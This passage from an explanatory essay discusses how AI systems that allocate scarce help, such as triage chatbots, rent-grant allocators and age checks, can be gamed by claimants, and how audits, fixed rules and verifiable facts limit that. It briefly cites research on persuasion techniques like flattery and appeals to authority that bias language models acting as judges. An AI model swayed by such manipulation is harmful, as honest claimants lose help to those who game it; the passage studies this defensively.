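In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) varied what patients told ChatGPT Health, the consumer chatbot described earlier, which underrated about half of clear emergencies. Adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3% in borderline cases, but had no significant effect in clear ones. Only about half of the changes were towards less urgent care. Statements about having no insurance or transport, or being unable to leave work, had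 no significant effect.

Test results mattered more. When a patient with a mild sore throat mentioned a negative strep test and a normal blood count, the chatbot always correctly advised staying at home. Without those results, it recommended more care than necessary in 13 of 16 responses. The extra caution is reasonable when a patient has had no tests, but someone who wants an appointment could make one more likely by leaving out a reassuring result.

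True information can also cause patients to lose protection they need. The chatbot displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 responses when a man said that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

Part of what looks like sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers ask for the answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same cases on six other models. On the four emergency cases, the models underrated urgency 17% of the time with the original exam-style prompt, 21% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and asked for a single letter, and 50% when the models could answer those messages freely. Every free answer counted as an error recommended same-day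 care, but the scoring required the emergency department. Many free answers also asked the patient to check or report something first, which a single-message test cannot follow up.

Across all 60 cases, the models were slightly more accurate on the patient-style messages with a one-letter answer (84.4%) than on the original prompts (81.8%). Everyday language therefore did not confuse these models much when the facts stayed the same. A doctor who reviewed the rewritten messages found that eight had changed the urgency or content of the case, and the researchers replaced those.

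The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports that the tools underrated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of cases and overrated it in 8% to 29%. No study reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. The studies defined errors differently, and the rates do not measure how many patients exaggerated.

### Articulate claimants and dishonest ones

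A claimant who explains her situation well may get more help than one who explains the same situation badly. This is unfair even if both are honest, and it calls for a different response than lying does. An allocator that gives less weight to polished claims would penalize people for writing well, or for getting help from a relative or an AI tool, and would still accept plainly worded lies.

In Yao and colleagues' results, good arguments achieved almost nothing and made-up facts often worked, which suggests that written criteria protect better against persuasive arguments than against false claims. Triage systems can make fluency matter less by having the model only identify symptoms and letting fixed rules decide. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes such a system, which maps 745 ways that patients might describe a problem to 184 standard symptoms.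 A mother who does not know the medical term can still trigger the right rule, but someone else can trigger the same rule by inventing the symptom.

None of these studies directly compares the effects of eloquence and exaggeration on an allocator that divides scarce help. Researchers could do so by taking claimants whose true need is known and writing four statements for each: plain and true, polished and true, plain and exaggerated, and polished and exaggerated. Comparing results for the two true statements would show how much the allocator rewards good writing, and comparing the two plain ones would show how much it rewards exaggeration. The claimants should compete for a fixed budget, so that the test also measures how much honest people lose when others exaggerate. A fifth version, in which claimants play down their need, would test whether the allocator detects when people ask for too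 little.

Researchers could also vary how well a patient communicates without changing the symptoms. The test materials in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) do this by stating, for example, that a patient speaks fluent English or needed an interpreter.

### Claiming to need less protection

Online services give children protections that adults don't get, such as limits on sexual or violent content. Many rely on users to state their own age, and a child who wants full access has a reason to claim to be older. The claimant gains by appearing to need less, which is the reverse of the incentive in the hospital bed example. Research for Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had given an age of 18 or over.

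AI companies have started to estimate age instead of relying on what users say. In November 2025 Character.AI, which lets people talk to AI characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chats and introduced age checks. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting whether ChatGPT users were under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the time of day it was used. Adults wrongly placed in the version for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie.

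In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even the most accurate software for estimating age from faces was off by an average of about three years on visa photographs. Suppose a service uses software with errors of about that size, spread in a bell curve around the true age with a standard deviation of four years. The table shows the results at three cut-offs.

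| Estimated age required for adult access | 16-year-olds let in | 20-year-olds kept out | 30-year-olds kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 31% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 11% | 60% | 1% |
| 25 | 1% | 89% | 11% |

A higher cut-off protects more children but keeps out more adults, who then have to prove their age some other way. That is a small inconvenience for most, but some have no identity document or do not want to give one to a chatbot company. Children can also get around the check by asking an older sibling to sit in front of the camera.

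The service has one advantage over a benefit office, which is that few adults gain anything by posing as children to a chatbot. It can therefore give everyone the protected version at first and check only those who claim to be adults, just as Townsend's insurer inspects only customers who make a claim.

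## How should an AI allocator ask for, check and use claims?

The rules that make honesty the best choice work only if the allocator keeps to them. A language model that judges each plea anew isn't following a fixed rule, so claimants have a reason to keep pleading. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, customers who only asked again or made an emotional appeal won a wrongful approval less than 2% of the time. But if every attempt had an independent 2% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about a third of the time. Few people would write 20 letters about a small refund, but an AI agent could send them in a minute. An allocator can prevent this by deciding each claim once and reopening it only when the claimant supplies a new fact that someone can check.

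Giving each plea the weight it seems to deserve also causes trouble, even when the allocator judges that weight correctly. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies an allocator that sees a score combining a person's true need with some exaggeration. People exaggerate more when the allocator gives the score more weight, and some are better at it than others. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case in which skill at exaggerating is unrelated to need. The error is the average squared gap between what people need and what they get, and ignoring the scores gives an error of 1.

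| Weight on the score | Error once people respond | Weight that would best fit the resulting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

An allocator that takes the scores at face value gives them a weight of 1 and does badly. If it keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest scores, it may settle at 0.7. Committing to 0.6 is better still, because people then exaggerate less. But those scores would justify a higher weight, and an allocator free to reconsider would raise it to 0.76. Claimants who expected this would exaggerate more from the start.

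Software can make it easier for an agency to commit to a rule. The agency can freeze the code before applications open and let an outside body confirm that it used the same version to decide every claim. Updating the model halfway through a round changes the rule, even if nobody meant to.

### How much should the model decide?

An agency can let the model gather facts and leave the decision to a coded rule. The model interviews claimants and fills in a form with details such as the rent they owe, and the rule uses the form to set each claimant's priority. A moving plea then affects the priority only if it changes an entry on the form. Claimants can still state false facts, so the form should show whether each entry comes from the claimant or from an independent record. A coded rule will also miss circumstances that nobody foresaw, such as a woman paying her rent on time only by cutting back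 on insulin.

Bounded discretion allows for such cases. Suppose 300 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, everyone above a fixed cut-off gets help, and the AI can move a score by up to 5 points. A plea can then change the result for only the 30 or so people within 5 points of the cut-off. But these people have the most to gain from a small exaggeration, and Li and Qiu's model supports drawing lots among them. It seems better to let the AI choose which claims deserve another question or a human reader. The woman with the insulin then still gets a hearing, but a good plea can't win money by itself.

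A model that decides alone can respond to anything a claimant says, including things that should not matter. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) describes seven persuasion techniques, including flattery and appeals to authority, that can bias language models acting as judges. The model's operator also cannot rely on instructions to set its priorities. When Shi and colleagues tried to make models allocate more fairly, instructions that mentioned rewards or penalties had more than twice the effect of appeals to shared values. Letting a model decide alone is most acceptable where mistakes are easy to reverse, as in sharing spare computing time.

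An agency can test any of these arrangements before using it. Lukk wrote 15 scenarios by hand, each with five versions of why the person needed help. An agency could do the same with its own criteria, keeping the relevant facts constant and varying the pleading to see whether the award changes. If it does, claimants will eventually find out that pleading affects awards.

### Rules learned from data

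Many allocators learn their rule from past cases. Such a rule can stop working once people know about it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a school that notices pupils do better if their parents own many books. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books and never open them.

Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule, f, that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) people based on their data. A Contestant with data x can change it to y at a cost of c(x, y), and chooses y to maximise

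f(y) − c(x, y).

The Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, so it changes the data only if doing so costs less than 2. The Jury's score is the share of people for whom the decision on the changed data matches the correct decision on the original data.

Suppose the school wants to admit families that had more than 100 books to begin with. A book costs $5 and a place is worth $200 to every family, so no family will buy more than 39 books. The school should require 140 books. A family with 101 books buys 39 and gets in, while a family with 100 would have to spend the full $200 and so gains nothing. The school makes no mistakes, but a deserving family has spent $195 on books it didn't want, and the Jury's score doesn't count this waste. The rule also fails if a place is worth $400 to a richer family, which could get in with only 61 books of its own.

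Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when the costs of changing one's data are separable. Separable costs depend on the gap between a value assigned to the new data and one assigned to the old, as with the price of books. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the approach beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the estimated costs were partly wrong.

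For costs in general, finding a nearly optimal rule is provably NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning no small change improves them. Both results concern the worst case. An agency with a short list of criteria can probably find a good rule by testing many rules in simulations, provided it knows how hard each criterion is to fake.

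### Measuring how easily people can game a rule

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this in Kenya. Lenders there use phone records to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers have learned to change how they use their phones. The researchers built an app that recorded phone use in a similar way, and 1,557 people installed it.

In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, which showed how phone use normally relates to traits such as income. In other weeks the app paid them for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each call they received. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours did.

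The researchers then trained two kinds of rule to predict each trait. The standard rule assumes that behaviour will stay the same. The robust rule assumes that each person will change a behaviour by

reward per action / cost of changing the behaviour,

and it aims to predict well after that change. The table shows both rules for income, with the weekly changes that the formula implies for a typical person.

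| Behaviour | Standard rule, cents per action | Expected change | Robust rule, cents per action | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | 1.3 more | +0.542 | 1.1 more |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | 11 fewer | −0.107 | 3 fewer |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 1.8 more | 0 | none |
| Evening texts | 0 | none | −0.121 | 2 fewer |

The robust rule gives texts sent much less weight, because people can easily send fewer. It changes the weight on calls only slightly.

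In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a particular trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomly chose which rule each person faced and whether the app showed them that rule. The table gives the typical error in payments across all the traits.

| Rule | Kept secret | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

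Revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When revealed, the robust rule had an error only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule. For income alone, the difference between the two revealed rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results may not carry over to aid. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, the average payment was about $4 a week, and people had to change their behavior rather than just make a false statement. Someone who could get a rent grant by writing a false sentence would have a stronger motive and an easier task.

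The method also disadvantages honest claimants who have no records. A description of pain is easy to fake, so a robust rule would give it little weight, although it may be the best evidence of need. These claimants need another way to qualify, such as an assessment by a nurse.

Without an experiment, an agency could estimate how hard each answer is to fake, but not very accurately. When Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers, to predict how Kenyans would respond, the difficulty implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, an agency can still measure the difficulty when people are already gaming a rule, but it has to vary the rule at random between people, which many aid agencies would hesitate to do with food or rent.

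### Training on gamed reports

Retraining the rule on recent cases can make the problem worse. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule based on three behaviours, the most informative of which was also the easiest to change. The rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new behaviour cut the error to 1,491, the next retraining raised it to 4,215, and the rule kept swinging back and forth. Each version looked accurate on the data used to train it. The robust rule had an error of 6.86. The researchers chose this case to show how badly retraining can fail. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining nearly caught up with the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse again.

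In those simulations the allocator knew each person's true label, but an AI allocator that learns from an agency's past decisions may not. Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants truthfully report an eviction notice, another 20 falsely report one, and caseworkers approve all 50. A model trained to predict approvals learns that mentioning a notice always leads to approval, although only 60% of the people who mentioned one told the truth. If 50 people lie in the next round while 30 still tell the truth, and the model approves all 80, the truthful share falls to 38%. A new model trained on those approvals would learn the same rule, and it would appear perfectly accurate because the approvals it is tested against include the false claims.

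The solution is to choose claims at random, investigate whether each is true, and train the model on the results. If staff investigate only claims that look suspicious, the model learns nothing about lies that look ordinary.

### Publishing the rule or keeping it secret

Agencies often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. In Colombia, for example, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget after officials learned the eligibility formula, according to an estimate cited in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study.

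Secrecy doesn't last, though. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can work them out from the decisions. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who studied a phone lender for several months, using 30 SIM cards to see which patterns of use led to loans, then took $30,000 in one day. AI agents could make such probing much easier. Secrecy also favours claimants with a knowledgeable adviser and makes wrong decisions hard to appeal.

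*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers a middle option, in which the allocator announces several possible rules, one of which is real. People then have to spread their efforts or guess, but finding the best set of rules to announce is NP-hard in general. Randomising the rule itself also makes gaming harder, but the 2020 paper objects that this defeats a main purpose of transparency, letting people know how the allocator will judge them.

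An AI allocator should probably publish its criteria, their weights, the penalties and the chance of an audit, and keep secret only which claims staff will audit and how the software detects forgeries. Publishing the audit rate helps deter lying, but if the list of audits were published in advance, everyone not on it would know they could lie safely. The published rule also has to be easy to follow. Focus groups in Kenya struggled with decimals, so the app quoted "3 Ksh per 10 text messages" instead of 0.3 Ksh per message and let people try different amounts with sliders.

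### Claimants with many names

The fraudster's 30 SIM cards also point to a weakness in every rule that limits what each claimant can get. A claimant may get more by registering under several names. Under the uniform rule, hospitals that needed 40 and 80 boxes of gowns received 40 and 60 out of 100, and neither could gain by misstating its need. But if the larger hospital registers as two hospitals that need 40 each, the allocator gives each of the three claimants 33.3 boxes. The larger hospital then gets 66.7 in total, and the smaller one drops from 40 to 33.3.

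A lottery is even easier to exploit. If 300 people apply for 100 grants of $500, each gets about $167 on average. Someone who enters under ten names gets more than $1,600 on average.

AI agents make this problem worse because one user can run any number of them, so a quota for each agent doesn't limit the user. The allocator should instead apply quotas, budgets and bans to the person or organisation that the agents represent, which means verifying who that is. One check can cover many later claims, which helps justify its cost. But identity checks shut out some eligible people, so the agency also needs a route for those without a smartphone or the usual documents.

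Coordinated claims can also defeat methods that compare claimants. Dai and colleagues describe a 2022 design by Yin and co-authors that detects lies this way when all claimants have the same pattern of need. If one person controls most of the accounts, the false pattern looks normal, so honest claimants stand out as suspicious.

But similar wording is poor evidence of a conspiracy, because thousands of honest people may use the same AI assistant to write their claims. Shared bank accounts are better evidence, though relatives sometimes share one for ordinary reasons.

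### Forged documents and cheaper checks

AI can make it cheaper both to fake a payslip and to inspect one. Cheaper inspection helps if it stays accurate. In the earlier example of the favoured-claimant rule, each check cost 0.08 units and the best checking rate was 60%. If the cost fell to 0.02, the best rate would rise to 80%, and the net value would rise from 0.608 to 0.649. But this calculation assumes that checks never miss a lie.

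A convincing forgery can pass a check that looks only at the document, but it does not change the employer's payroll or the landlord's accounts. An allocator is therefore better protected if it asks the employer or landlord to confirm a fact than if it asks the claimant for a clearer photograph. AI can contact these sources and compare their answers with the claim. People who are paid in cash or rent informally may have no source that can confirm their claim, and the allocator should not treat that as a sign of lying.

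Forgery and detection tools both change quickly, so a detection rate measured last year, or on a different kind of document, may be badly wrong. An agency has to keep measuring its own detection rate.

### A design for 100 grants

Suppose an AI system awards 100 emergency rent grants of $500, and staff have time to audit 20 of them afterwards. If they choose the 20 at random and every audit finds the truth, a false claim has a 20% chance of being caught. By the earlier formula, deterring a liar then takes a penalty worth $2,000 on top of repaying the grant, which few people who apply for rent money could pay.

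Automatically checking every award reduces the penalty if the checks work well. The table assumes that someone who lies would have received nothing if they had told the truth.

| Checks after the award | False claims exposed | Penalty needed on top of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random staff audits | 20% | $2,000 |
| Automated check of every award | 60% | $333 |
| The same check after forgeries improve | 25% | $1,500 |
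| Automated check that catches 60%, plus 10 random staff audits | 64% | $281 |
| The same combination after forgeries improve | 32.5% | $1,038 |

The second and third rows assume that the agency can penalise people based on the automated check alone, which it should not do. If 10 of the 100 claims are false and the check wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, it flags six false claims and four or five honest ones. In the last two rows, staff therefore draw 10 awards at random before the check runs, then use their other 10 audits to investigate the awards it flags.

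The random audits also measure how common misreporting is. When forgeries improve in this example, the number of flags falls from about ten to seven, which could easily be mistaken for a rise in honesty. The random audits would still find false claims at the same rate, including ones the software had passed. Ten audits are too few to show much on their own, since they would find no false claims about a third of the time. After ten rounds, the agency could estimate the share of false claims to within about 6 percentage points.

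Exclusion from future grants could replace most of the fine. A three-year exclusion costs a claimant about $500 if they would otherwise have a one-in-three chance of a grant each year. That is enough if the checks expose at least half of false claims, which requires the automated check to catch about 44%. If forgery pushes detection below that, the agency should improve the checks, for example by asking landlords to confirm arrears, instead of pursuing fines that claimants cannot pay. Exclusion works only if people cannot return under another name, so the agency should verify each recipient's identity.

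An AI allocator should ask for facts that someone can confirm. "How much rent did you owe on 1 November, and to whom?" is better than "How badly do you need this grant?"

The fixed amount acts as a cap, so people who already qualify gain nothing by exaggerating. Lowering the cap does not always make lying easier to deter. With 200 grants of $250, automated checks that catch 60% of lies would need a penalty of only $167 to deter lying. But 20 staff audits would now cover just 10% of awards, so without automated checks the penalty would rise to $2,250.

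People refused a grant should be able to say which recorded fact is wrong and how to confirm it. A staff member should then check that fact and apply the same rule again. This lets honest people correct mistakes without rewarding those who simply make their original plea more emotional. The agency could reserve a few grants for successful appeals. Someone accused of lying should keep the money until the appeal is over, and staff should phone people who do not reply.

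### Choices the designer has to make openly

Calculations can show how large a penalty has to be, but not whether it is right to punish a lie by withholding help the person may badly need next year. The designer also has to decide what counts as need and whether its cause matters, as it affected the models' choices in Lukk's tests. A scheme could favour the person who owes most, the family with most children, or the household that $500 is most likely to keep in its home. An agency might defend or reject considering the cause, but it should not adopt that rule by accident because a model learned it from old decisions.

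Asking people who apply for help with rent to submit every bank statement would expose more false claims, but it would also deter some people who qualify and reveal private information unrelated to rent. Giving little weight to claims that no one can confirm reduces gaming, but it disadvantages people whose lives leave few records.

The designer should state how bad each kind of error is, preferably as a number that others can dispute.
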